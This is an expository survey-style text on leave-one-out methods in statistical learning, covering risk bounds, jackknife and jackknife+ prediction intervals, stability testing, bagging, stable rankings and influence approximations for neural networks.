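These effects can balance when the inputs are lists of numbers. Suppose the same unknown threshold determines the correct label for every number in every list, and one wrong label makes the whole list wrong. The algorithm again answers "yes" for every number at or above the smallest "yes" number in its training lists. In a pool of n + 1 lists, only the list that contains the smallest "yes" number can cause a leave-one-out mistake. The expected risk is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), however long the lists are.

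Li proves a similar result for generated text. To reach a risk of ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of training texts needed is at most a constant times

(D + log(1/δ))/ε,

where D is the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension of the class of next-token rules, an extension of the VC dimension to many labels. The length of the texts doesn't matter. An earlier bound by Joshi and colleagues grows with the logarithm of the length. Hanneke and colleagues removed that dependence, but their bound multiplies two measures of the class's complexity.

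The proof treats each complete text as one label and uses the one-inclusion graph. Li found a class for which D rises from 2 to at least 3 when we go from single tokens to complete texts. The proof therefore uses a new quantity, the parity dimension, which doesn't increase in this step and is never larger than D. The parity dimension still limits the number of leave-one-out mistakes, and the majority vote then gives the high-probability bound.

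The theorem assumes that some rule in the class generates every training text exactly and that generation always stops. It concerns only how many examples are needed. The one-inclusion graph would be far too large to build for a real language model.

### Information about the left-out example

Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information*, use the same pool to connect risk with information theory. Choose one of the n + 1 examples at random, train on the others, and list the losses on all n + 1. Their measure is the amount by which this list reduces our uncertainty about which example we left out, when we already know the pool. It can't exceed the initial uncertainty, ln(n + 1). For an algorithm with zero training error and a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that

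E[risk] ≤ information/ln(n + 1).

When the loss is 0 or 1, only the left-out example can have a loss of 1, so a mistake identifies it. For the threshold rule and a pool of five that includes a "yes" example, a mistake happens with probability 1/5. A list of zeros is also informative, because it shows that we didn't leave out the smallest "yes" example. The total information is 0.50 out of a possible 1.61, which gives a bound of 31%, while the true probability of a mistake is 20%. With a pool of 100, the bound is 1.2% and the true probability is 1%.

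If we don't know the pool, a list of zeros gives no information, and the bound becomes an equality. For algorithms with nonzero training error, the expected generalisation gap is at most the square root of twice the information.

Earlier information-theoretic bounds measured how much information the fitted model contains about the training data, so they can be far larger than the risk. For example, an algorithm could encode its whole training set in the later digits of its threshold. The model would then determine which example was left out, and the bound would be 100% even when the risk is tiny. Measuring only the information in the losses avoids this problem, because the extra digits need not affect any predictions.

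Haghifam and colleagues used this measure to prove the first information-theoretic bound of the optimal order, d/n, for every class with finite VC dimension d. Their proof starts from the fact that the one-inclusion graph algorithm makes at most d leave-one-out mistakes. For large n, the resulting bound is about 2d/(n + 1), twice the bound from counting those mistakes directly.

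## Prediction intervals from leave-one-out residuals

Leave-one-out errors can also turn a single prediction into a prediction interval, a range that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability 1 − α, so α = 0.1 for a 90% interval. This probability, called the coverage, is an average over training samples and new examples. Ideally, the interval would have the chosen coverage for every distribution and every learning algorithm, with worse models getting wider intervals.

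### From training residuals to the jackknife interval

The simplest interval is the prediction plus or minus a typical training residual, the absolute difference between a label and its fitted value. For the running sample 2, 4, 6, 12, the mean predicts 6 and the training residuals are 4, 2, 0 and 6. If the error on a new observation were exchangeable with these four, it would be the largest of the five with probability 1/5, so for 80% coverage we would use the largest residual, giving an interval from 0 to 12. In general, for n observations and target coverage 1 − α, we use the k-th smallest residual, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With four observations and a 90% target, k is 5 but there are only four residuals, so the interval has to be infinite.

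The error on a new point isn't exchangeable with the training residuals, because the model was fitted to the training examples. When least squares fits every label perfectly, an interval built from those residuals has zero width.

The jackknife interval uses leave-one-out residuals instead. For the running sample they are 5.33, 2.67, 0 and 8, so the 80% interval is 6 ± 8, or −2 to 14.

### When the jackknife interval fails

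The residuals come from models trained on n − 1 examples, but the interval is centred on the full model's prediction. If the full model makes larger errors than the leave-one-out models, the interval can miss the true label far too often. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. Every label is 0 and inputs never repeat. Given n examples, the algorithm predicts 0 at its training inputs and n everywhere else. With 100 examples, each leave-one-out model predicts 99 at the removed input, so every residual is 99. The full model predicts 100 at a new input, so the interval runs from 1 to 199 and never contains the true label, 0.

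Ordinary least squares can have a milder version of this problem. Barber and colleagues simulated 100 training examples with 5 to 200 inputs each and set the target coverage at 90%. With 100 inputs, the jackknife interval contained the outcome only about half the time.

With as many inputs as examples, exactly one set of weights fits all the labels, and fitting the noise can make those weights very large. When we leave out one example, many sets of weights fit the other 99, and the algorithm picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is therefore never larger than the full model's, and is often much smaller. The leave-one-out models' predictions are less erratic as a result, so their residuals understate the full model's errors.

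### The jackknife+

The jackknife+ attaches each residual to the prediction of the model that produced it. For each example i, we train without it and compute the residual Rᵢ. We then use the same model to predict the new outcome, and call this prediction mᵢ. The interval runs from

the α(n + 1)-th smallest value of mᵢ − Rᵢ, rounding down,

to

the (1 − α)(n + 1)-th smallest value of mᵢ + Rᵢ, rounding up.

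For the running sample, this gives:

| Example left out | Prediction mᵢ | Residual Rᵢ | mᵢ − Rᵢ | mᵢ + Rᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.33 | 5.33 | 2 | 12.67 |
| 4 | 6.67 | 2.67 | 4 | 9.33 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | −4 | 12 |

For an 80% target, we take the smallest value in the fourth column and the largest in the fifth, so the interval runs from −4 to 12.67. It is slightly wider and lower than the jackknife interval, because the largest residual comes from a model that predicts only 4.

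In the extreme example, every leave-one-out model predicts 99 with a residual of 99, so the jackknife+ interval runs from 0 to 198 and contains the outcome. In the least-squares simulation with 100 inputs, the jackknife+ coverage stayed at about 90%, with intervals only slightly wider than the jackknife's.

### The tournament argument

Barber and colleagues prove that, for exchangeable data and a symmetric algorithm, the jackknife+ interval contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − 2α. An interval with a 90% coverage target is therefore guaranteed only 80% coverage.

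The proof pools the n training examples with the new example. For each pair in the pool, we train a model on all the other examples and compare its errors on the two we left out. We call an example strange if it has the larger error in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its comparisons.

If the outcome lies above the jackknife+ interval, it exceeds mᵢ + Rᵢ for at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the training examples. In each of these cases, the model trained without example i has a larger error on the new example than on example i. The new example therefore has the larger error in enough comparisons to be strange. The same holds if the outcome lies below the interval.

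Suppose n = 99 and α = 0.1. A strange example wins at least 90 of its 99 games, so it fails to win at most 9. If there are s strange examples, they play s(s − 1)/2 games among themselves, and in each game at least one of them fails to win. Hence

s(s − 1)/2 ≤ 9s,

so s is at most 19. Each of the 100 examples is equally likely to be the new one, so the new example is strange with probability at most 19%. The coverage is at least 81%, slightly better than the general bound.

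For very small samples the difference is larger. In the running example, a strange observation must win all four of its games, and at most one of the five observations can do that. The interval from −4 to 12.67 therefore has guaranteed coverage of at least 80%, whereas the general bound gives only 60%.

### Why the target is usually met

If each example had the same error in all its games, the tournament would be a simple ranking. Only the top 10 of 100 could win 90 games, and the interval would miss at most 10% of the time. The other 9 percentage points come from cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Nineteen examples can all be strange if each beats the 81 that aren't strange and nine of the other strange ones. Cycles are possible because every game uses a different model. When removing one example hardly changes the model, the results are close to a ranking.

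The mean predictor can meet the target exactly. For skewed data, Barber and colleagues suggest keeping the sign of each residual and allowing a separate error probability at each end. Adding each signed residual to the prediction from the same leave-one-out model then gives the left-out observation. With an error probability of 20% at each end, the interval for the running sample extends from its smallest observation, 2, to its largest, 12. For any continuous distribution, a fifth draw falls between the smallest and largest of the first four with the target probability of 60%.

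However, no proof can guarantee the target coverage for every algorithm. Barber and colleagues construct an algorithm whose coverage is close to 1 − 2α in large samples. About a fraction 2α of the examples are hard, and the algorithm predicts all the others perfectly. Every example carries a random plus or minus sign, and the product of the signs in the training set determines the direction of all predictions at hard inputs, so removing one example can reverse them all. A hard example whose error is small in one direction has a large error in the other, so it beats about half of the other hard examples, as well as all the easy ones. This is just enough for nearly every hard example to be strange, and the interval misses almost all of them. With the published constants, coverage is provably below a 90% target only for samples of more than about 38,000, although a more careful version of the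 construction would need fewer.

A more cautious method, the jackknife-minmax, guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α. It takes the range from the smallest to the largest leave-one-out prediction and extends each end by the residual that the jackknife uses. For the running sample, this gives an interval from −4 to 15.33. In the simulations, its coverage was typically above the target, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

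### Coverage for stable algorithms

Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − ν, removing one training example changes the prediction at a new input by at most ε. Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife interval, widened by ε at each end, then has coverage of at least

1 − α − 2√ν.

When the jackknife+ interval is widened by 2ε at each end, the bound is 1 − α − 4√ν. This bound is lower because the proof first compares the jackknife+ with the plain jackknife.

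The proof of the first bound uses a hypothetical case in which every leave-one-out model is also trained on the new example. All n + 1 errors would then be exchangeable, and the coverage would be at least 1 − α. The actual models lack the new example, but for a stable algorithm this rarely makes much difference.

The widening can be essential. In the extreme example, every outcome is exactly 0, and removing one training example changes the prediction at a new input only from 100 to 99, so ε = 1 and ν = 0. The jackknife interval, 1 to 199, never contains the outcome, but it always does once it is widened by 1 at each end. The example depends on all the outcomes being the same. If the outcome's probability density, given the input, never exceeds c, the widening adds at most 2εc to the jackknife's coverage, so it hardly matters when ε is small.

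For predictions that average the k nearest neighbours, ε = 0 and ν = k/n. With k = 5, 10,000 examples and a 90% target, the lower bounds on coverage are 85.5% for the jackknife and 81.1% for the jackknife+. The jackknife+ bound is barely better than the 80% that holds without any stability, and below 8,000 examples it is worse. Stability explains why coverage approaches the target in large samples, but these bounds are too loose to show that coverage is close to the target in small ones.

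Intervals from training residuals also need pointwise stability (at the removed example's own input), which ridge regression can have but nearest-neighbour methods generally lack.

All these guarantees average over training samples, so some samples could give intervals with much lower coverage. *PRESCCO* (2026), which applies the jackknife+ to patient data, notes that coverage for a particular sample can be arbitrarily low without further assumptions. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) guarantees coverage for most individual samples, but this guarantee requires the model to stay stable when many examples change, not just one.

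### Folds, costs and experiments

The jackknife+ normally needs n fits, and each new prediction uses all n models. CV+, its k-fold version, needs only k, because all the residuals in a fold come from the same model. For n examples, its coverage is at least

1 − 2α − √(2/n),

and a more detailed formula gives 78.2% for 1,000 examples, ten folds and a 90% target. The intervals are usually slightly wider because each model trains on less data.

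Split conformal prediction requires even less computation. It trains one model on part of the data and computes residuals on the rest, which guarantees coverage of 1 − α. Full conformal prediction has the same guarantee without splitting the data, but it must refit the model for every candidate outcome at every new input.

Barber and colleagues compared most of these methods on data about crime rates, blog comments and medical visits, using ridge regression, random forests and neural networks. They trained on 200 examples and repeated each experiment 20 times. The jackknife and jackknife+ had coverage very close to the 90% target, with intervals of similar width. Where the two differed, the algorithm was less stable, and the jackknife+ had slightly higher coverage and slightly wider intervals. Ten-fold CV+ typically gave slightly wider intervals than the jackknife+, and split conformal prediction,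 which trained on only 100 examples, sometimes gave much wider ones.

Some models don't require the n refits. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) applies the method to ensembles such as random forests, whose already fitted models supply the leave-one-out predictions, as they did for the forests' standard errors. *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) builds the intervals from approximate leave-one-out fits and bounds the resulting loss of coverage.

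Other researchers have recently tried to narrow the intervals or sharpen the guarantee. Cross-conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk introduced in 2015, uses the same residuals as CV+, and its prediction set always lies inside the CV+ interval. *Improving the Statistical Efficiency of Cross-Conformal Prediction* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2025) gives variants that produce smaller sets and keep the worst-case coverage guarantee of 1 − 2α. Lei proves that the coverage of cross-conformal prediction approaches 1 − α in large samples if the algorithm is stable enough.

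### Data that are not exchangeable

In a time series, the jackknife interval can fail even when the algorithm is stable. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each day's value is the sum of two random shocks, that day's and the previous day's. The task is to predict tomorrow's value from today's. When we leave out a day in the middle of the series, the days after it still contain information about its shock, but we have no later days to learn from when we forecast tomorrow. The leave-one-out residuals therefore come from an easier problem, so the interval is too narrow.

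Their remedy is to also leave out a window of the following days. In simulated series of 200 days, with 50 measurements a day, they left out five extra days each time. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target for all five algorithms they tried, while the plain jackknife fell below it for several, including ridge regression and nearest neighbours. The prediction regions were also smaller than those from split conformal prediction. On measurements from solar power plants, the plain jackknife's coverage with nearest neighbours was well below 90%, and leaving out a window brought it close to the target.

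Jiang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on coverage for stable algorithms when the dependence between distant days fades quickly. For two nearest neighbours, 200 days and five extra days left out, the bound is 38%, far below the simulated coverage, which was again close to 90%.

Liu and Xu (2026), in *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals*, avoid assuming exchangeability over time by comparing places instead. In one example, they estimate what California's cigarette sales would have been in 1995 without Proposition 99. They leave out California together with each of 38 other states in turn, predict both states' 1995 sales from the remaining 37, and attach the other state's residual to the prediction for California.

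The tournament then has 39 players. Using the third most extreme value at each end guarantees coverage of 87%, and using the second guarantees 92%. Both guarantees require the states' prediction errors to be exchangeable, so California must be no harder to predict than the others. Using the same prediction rule for every state doesn't ensure this. In simulations where the treated unit depended more strongly on a drifting trend than any other unit, intervals based on two standard methods, difference-in-differences and synthetic control, covered the true effect too rarely.

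## Checking, enforcing and approximating stability

Most of the guarantees discussed so far require a proof that the algorithm is stable, and for many modern algorithms nobody has one. A user can still run the algorithm to check how stable it appears, or change it to make it stable.

### Testing an algorithm by running it

The obvious way to check stability is to train with and without one example and compare the predictions. In *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, Kim and Barber (2021) work out how much can be learned this way. They use the stability condition from the jackknife's coverage guarantees, which requires that removing one of n training examples changes the prediction at a new point by more than ε with probability at most ν.

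A test receives N labelled examples and either certifies the algorithm as stable or doesn't. It can run the algorithm as often as it likes, on real, resampled or invented data, and can use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. It has no access to the algorithm's code. The only requirement is that, for every algorithm and data distribution, the test certifies an unstable algorithm with probability at most α.

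The simplest such test splits the data into N/n separate samples of n examples. It trains on each sample with and without its last example, compares the two predictions at a fresh input, and certifies the algorithm if few of the changes exceed ε. This looks wasteful, because it uses each example only once. But Kim and Barber prove that no test can certify a stable algorithm with probability above

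α × ((1 − ν*)/(1 − ν))^(N/n),

where ν* is the true probability of a change larger than ε. For α = ν = 0.1 and an algorithm whose predictions never change by more than ε, the limits are:

| Labelled examples available | Highest possible chance of certification |
|---|---|
| n | 11% |
| 5n | 17% |
| 10n | 29% |
| 20n | 82% |
| 22n | 100% |

The simple test reaches all these values. With ν = 0.01, certain success takes 230n examples.

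People may have that much data if they only want to know how an algorithm behaves on small samples. But those who want to justify a jackknife interval usually train on all their data, so N = n. In that case, the best test trains the algorithm only twice. If the prediction changes by more than ε, the test does not certify stability. Otherwise, it certifies stability with probability 1/9.

### Why extra runs don't help

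Suppose a test uses 1,000 labelled examples and, for n = 1,000, certifies a perfectly stable algorithm with probability q. The labels are real numbers, so there is some value that the test will almost surely never feed to the algorithm. We can change the distribution so that each label takes this value with probability slightly above 0.0105%, and change the algorithm so that it adds a huge amount to every prediction whenever it trains on 1,000 examples that include the value.

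A sample of 1,000 now contains the value slightly more than 10% of the time, so the altered algorithm is unstable. But almost 90% of the time the user's data don't contain the value, and every run of the test comes out as it would have with the original algorithm. The test therefore wrongly certifies the altered algorithm with a probability of almost 0.9q. That probability can't exceed 0.1, so q is at most about 0.11.

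Knowing that the algorithm returns only simple models, such as linear or even constant ones, hardly helps, because the instability can lie in how the algorithm chooses a model from the data. Estimating ε instead of asking for a yes/no answer doesn't help either, because Kim and Barber show that any universally valid upper bound on ε would give a valid test.

The argument works only if there is a value that the test never tries. In *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, Luo and Barber (2024) study the case of finitely many possible values and limited computation. If there are only two labels, a test can try both, so the limit based on labels no longer applies. A similar limit based on inputs remains unless the test can try a substantial share of all possible inputs. For example, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey.

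The limit based on inputs also counts unlabelled examples, so a large unlabelled collection might allow a better test, but Luo and Barber leave open whether such a test exists. They also show that, with a budget of ten training runs on n examples, a test has at most a 29% chance of certifying stability in the setting of the table, however much data there is. A randomized algorithm may be unstable only on random seeds that the test never tries.

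These results assume that the tester knows nothing about the algorithm. Luo and Barber suggest studying cases where part of the algorithm is known, such as a simple regression on features from a complicated model. A user can also compute all n leave-one-out changes on a given data set. This shows exactly how stable the algorithm is to leaving out one point from that data set, but doesn't guarantee the same stability on another.

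### Averaging over subsamples

Bagging, the averaging method behind random forests, avoids the need for a test by making the algorithm stable. In the version called subbagging, each model trains on a random subset, or bag, of m examples drawn without replacement. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, prove a guarantee for any algorithm whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. Let p = m/n. For every data set and every test point, the fraction ν of examples whose removal changes the average over all possible bags by more than ε satisfies

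ν × ε² ≤ p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

To see why, fix a test point and let y be the prediction from a random bag. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the bag contains example i and 0 otherwise. Removing example i leaves only the bags without it, which changes the average prediction by Cov(y, Iᵢ)/(1 − p). The infinitesimal jackknife for random forests uses the same kind of covariance.

Each Iᵢ has variance p(1 − p), and the Iᵢ are almost uncorrelated, so each accounts for a separate share of the variance of y. That share is Cov(y, Iᵢ)²/(p(1 − p)), and the shares can't add up to much more than the variance of y, which is at most ¼ because y lies between 0 and 1. The squared changes from all n removals therefore add up to at most about p/(4(1 − p)), whatever the value of n, so only a few removals can have a large effect. For half-size bags, this bound is ¼.

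Averaging over bags makes the majority rule more stable. With 50 heads and 50 tails, removing one head switches the rule's prediction from heads to tails. If we average the rule over all bags of 51 flips, the output is the fraction of bags with more heads than tails. Removing one head lowers that fraction from 50% to about 46%.

The size of the bags determines how strong the guarantee is. For 500 examples:

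| Bag size | At most 5% of removals change a prediction by more than | Largest possible change from one removal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 250 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 450 | 0.30 | 0.9 |

The bound for half-size bags is nearly the best possible. Soloff and colleagues construct an algorithm for which more than 5% of removals have an effect of about 0.08.

The last column shows why the guarantee covers most removals but not all. Suppose an algorithm predicts 1 at inputs it has trained on and 0 everywhere else. After bagging, the prediction at a training input is p, the fraction of bags that contain it, and removing that example lowers the prediction to 0. For a given test input, only one example's removal can have this effect. But every training example has this effect on its own prediction, so bagging doesn't ensure pointwise stability, and the bagged algorithm's training error can still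 be far below its risk, though the leave-one-out error remains a sound estimate of that risk.

Earlier bounds, including those of Elisseeff and colleagues, guaranteed an average change of order 1/√n for an arbitrary algorithm only when each bag held about √n examples. The new bound guarantees the same order when each bag holds half of the n examples. For n = 500, the average change is at most 0.022 when an example is removed, and at most twice that when one is replaced.

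For unbounded predictions, Soloff and colleagues measure changes relative to how much the predictions vary between bags. Alternatively, they cut off each prediction at the smallest and largest training labels, which adds at most 2/n to ν when those labels are distinct.

The guarantee may still be too weak for its intended use. For a jackknife interval widened by ε at each end, the guaranteed coverage is 2√ν below the target, so guaranteeing 80% coverage with a 90% target requires ν = 0.0025. With bags half the size of the dataset, ε is then 0.45 for 500 examples, which is useless for outcomes between 0 and 1, and 0.03 for 100,000 examples.

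### What the averaging costs

The formula describes an average over all possible bags. With only B random bags, the limit on the change rises by √((2/B) ln(4/ν′)), and the allowed fraction of exceptions rises by ν′. For ν′ = 0.05, the limit on the change rises by 0.03 with 10,000 bags and by 0.30 with 100. Keeping the guarantee as strong as it is for all possible bags takes about as many bags as there are examples, which Soloff and colleagues call typically unrealistic.

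Accuracy also falls, because each model trains on less data. In the earlier problem with 50 unknown coefficients and 60 examples, a half-size bag provides only 30 equations, so every model is little better than a guess. Larger bags reduce this loss of accuracy but weaken the stability guarantee.

Bagging can also improve accuracy. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes Grandvalet's 2004 explanation, which is that bagging reduces the effect of highly influential examples because many bags don't contain them. This improves accuracy if those examples are misleading and reduces it if they are informative.

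Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, study how much accuracy any method must give up to reach a given level of stability. For some problems, there is a threshold for how much one observation may affect the estimate. A limit above the threshold reduces accuracy very little, but under a limit below it, no estimator does much better than a constant. For other problems, accuracy falls gradually as the limit tightens. Limiting the average effect of an observation is never stricter than limiting the largest effect, but the difference depends on the problem. The two limits allow about the same accuracy for the mean of bounded data, but limiting the largest effect reduces accuracy more when the data are heavy-tailed.

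Averaging can also protect against other changes to the data. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber and Samworth, 2026) gives a general bound that depends on the type of change and the type of averaging, but not on the algorithm. For example, we could make many copies of the data, add random noise to each, and average the resulting predictions. If the predictions lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, shifting one data value by 0.1 changes the average by at most 0.04, because the shift barely changes the distribution of the noisy data.

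### Rankings

A small change in a score can still reverse a decision based on it. In the coin example, the averaged output falls only from 50% to 46%, but that is enough to change which side it favours. Lists of the best k items have the same problem whenever two scores near the cutoff are almost equal.

In *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) solve this by sometimes returning more than k items. They call a method stable if, for most examples, the lists with and without that example share at least k items. Their method includes an item if moving the scores by a total distance of less than ε could put it in the top k by a margin of ε/√2. With two items and k = 1, it returns both when their scores differ by less than ε/√2. If the scores move by less than ε for all but a fraction ν of removals, the lists share at least k items for all but the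 same fraction, however many items there are. Bagging can provide scores that are this stable.

They tested the method on Netflix film ratings, drawing 1,000 users at a time and listing the top 20 of 17,770 films. With the ordinary method, the lists made before and after removing one user shared fewer than 20 films 12% of the time on average, and 85% of the time in the worst of 100 trials. With ε = 0.01, their method reduced these figures to 0.9% and 3.8%, and its lists had 21.2 films on average.

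The theorem probably doesn't explain this success. It requires the whole set of scores to move by less than 0.01 for most removals, but removing one user's rating of a film with ten other ratings can shift that film's average by 0.1. The low figures were measured on these data and may not hold on others.

For full rankings, the method returns every ordering that is plausible given the scores. In simulations that ranked five regression coefficients from 50 observations, the results before and after removing one observation had no ordering in common 1.6% of the time, compared with 17.6% for ordinary ranking. The method returned 1.76 orderings on average.

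### Following every step of training

The limits on testing don't apply if we can examine how the algorithm works. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker do this for networks trained by gradient descent. After each training step, they compute an interval for every weight that contains all the values it could have reached if up to k training examples had been replaced. Passing a test example through the final intervals gives a range for its loss, and the width of that range is a proven upper bound on how much the replacements can change the loss.

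This limit holds only near the observed data set, but the expected generalisation gap is an average over all data sets. To connect the two, they also compute limits for larger numbers of replacements and give less weight to more distant data sets. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that, with 95% confidence, the expected gap is at most 3.9 times the largest weighted limit. With their default weights, this factor is the same for every sample size.

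The method doesn't require a convex or smooth loss, but the range of possible losses must stay finite even if every training example changes. The random choices made during training also stay fixed. In experiments, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds with valid proofs. Some methods that replace proved constants with numerical estimates gave values below the true gap, so those values weren't valid bounds.

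The networks were small. In the tests with language models, the certified part was a classifier that used the model's output to detect hate speech, and the language model stayed fixed. Larger networks are difficult to certify because the intervals ignore relationships between quantities. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic puts the weight minus itself between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always 0. Such errors build up with more layers and training steps. A lower certified bound can therefore reflect more accurate intervals rather than better generalisation.

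### Approximating a refit

Knowing how a particular example affected a model is often useful, even without a guarantee. Retraining a large model without each example in turn takes far too much computation, but the Newton approximation mentioned earlier for the leave-one-out error can also help here.

Let w be the parameters that minimise the average training loss, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i at w. The n gradients add up to zero at the minimum, so without example i the remaining ones add up to −gᵢ. One step of Newton's method from w then gives

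parameters without example i ≈ w + (1/n)H⁻¹gᵢ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes its curvature. The estimated change in the loss at a test point is (1/n) × gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, where g is the gradient of the loss at that point. Once we have calculated H⁻¹g, a single inner product gives the estimate for each training example.

When we remove the 12 from the running sample, the formula gives the infinitesimal jackknife's answer for the mean, 6 − 12/(4 × 2) = 4.5, instead of the true 4. If we use only the curvature of the three remaining losses, H drops from 2 to 1.5 and the formula gives exactly 4.

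The error can be much larger for an example with high leverage. In the earlier straight-line fit, removing the point at input 10 raises the prediction there from 12.24 to 20. The simple formula gives a rise of only 0.23, about one thirty-third of the true change, so it is least accurate for the example with the greatest influence. Correcting the curvature makes the formula exact for least squares but only approximate for other losses, because their curvature changes as the parameters move.

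Neural networks cause further difficulties:

- Training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, so the starting assumption is false.
- The loss may have several minima. Retraining can end in a different one, but a single step estimates only a small movement around the current one.
- Many directions have almost no curvature, so H may have no inverse. The usual remedy adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. If a direction has curvature 0.001 and the constant is 0.1, the estimated movement in that direction shrinks by a factor of about 100.
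- For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so the calculation needs an approximation to H as well.

In 2025 Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced MAGIC, a method that differentiates through the whole training run instead of relying on the curvature at the end. They reported that, for large non-convex models, earlier estimates often correlated only weakly with the results of retraining, while MAGIC's were close to the best possible.

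Retraining can be a noisy standard of comparison. Suppose different random seeds give predictions with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing an example changes the average prediction by 0.001. We would need about 5,000 runs with the example and 5,000 without it to make the standard error of the difference as small as the effect.

### Memorisation in neural networks

An example's effect on its own prediction is usually easier to measure. The example's memorisation score is the probability that the network labels it correctly after training with it, minus the same probability after training without it. The average score over all training examples equals the expected leave-one-out error minus the expected training error. If a network labels every training example correctly but would get 20% of them wrong when each is left out in turn, the average score is 0.2.

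In 2020 Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang estimated these scores for standard image collections without retraining for each example. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with the rest, much as a random forest reuses its trees. Many of the highly memorised images were unusual or mislabelled. In 2022 Gregor Bachmann and co-authors used the exact leave-one-out formula for kernel methods, which approximate very wide networks. They found that the leave-one-out error reflected how well the models generalised, even when the labels were random.

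Soloff and colleagues instead measured how removing a training example changes the prediction at a new input. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 40 units on 500 simulated examples, then retrained it without each example in turn. The changes in the prediction were slightly larger than the guarantee for bagging allows. Averaging 10,000 such networks, each trained on half the data, made the changes smaller. The experiment used one data set and one test point, so it provides little evidence about larger networks.

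A measured average like this can't replace γ in the earlier bounds, because γ must cover every data set, every possible replacement and every test point. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker found that, for a network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, the test point with the largest certified change in loss was far from where the data occur. They therefore also certify a version of stability that averages over test points from the data distribution but still allows any replacement in the training set.
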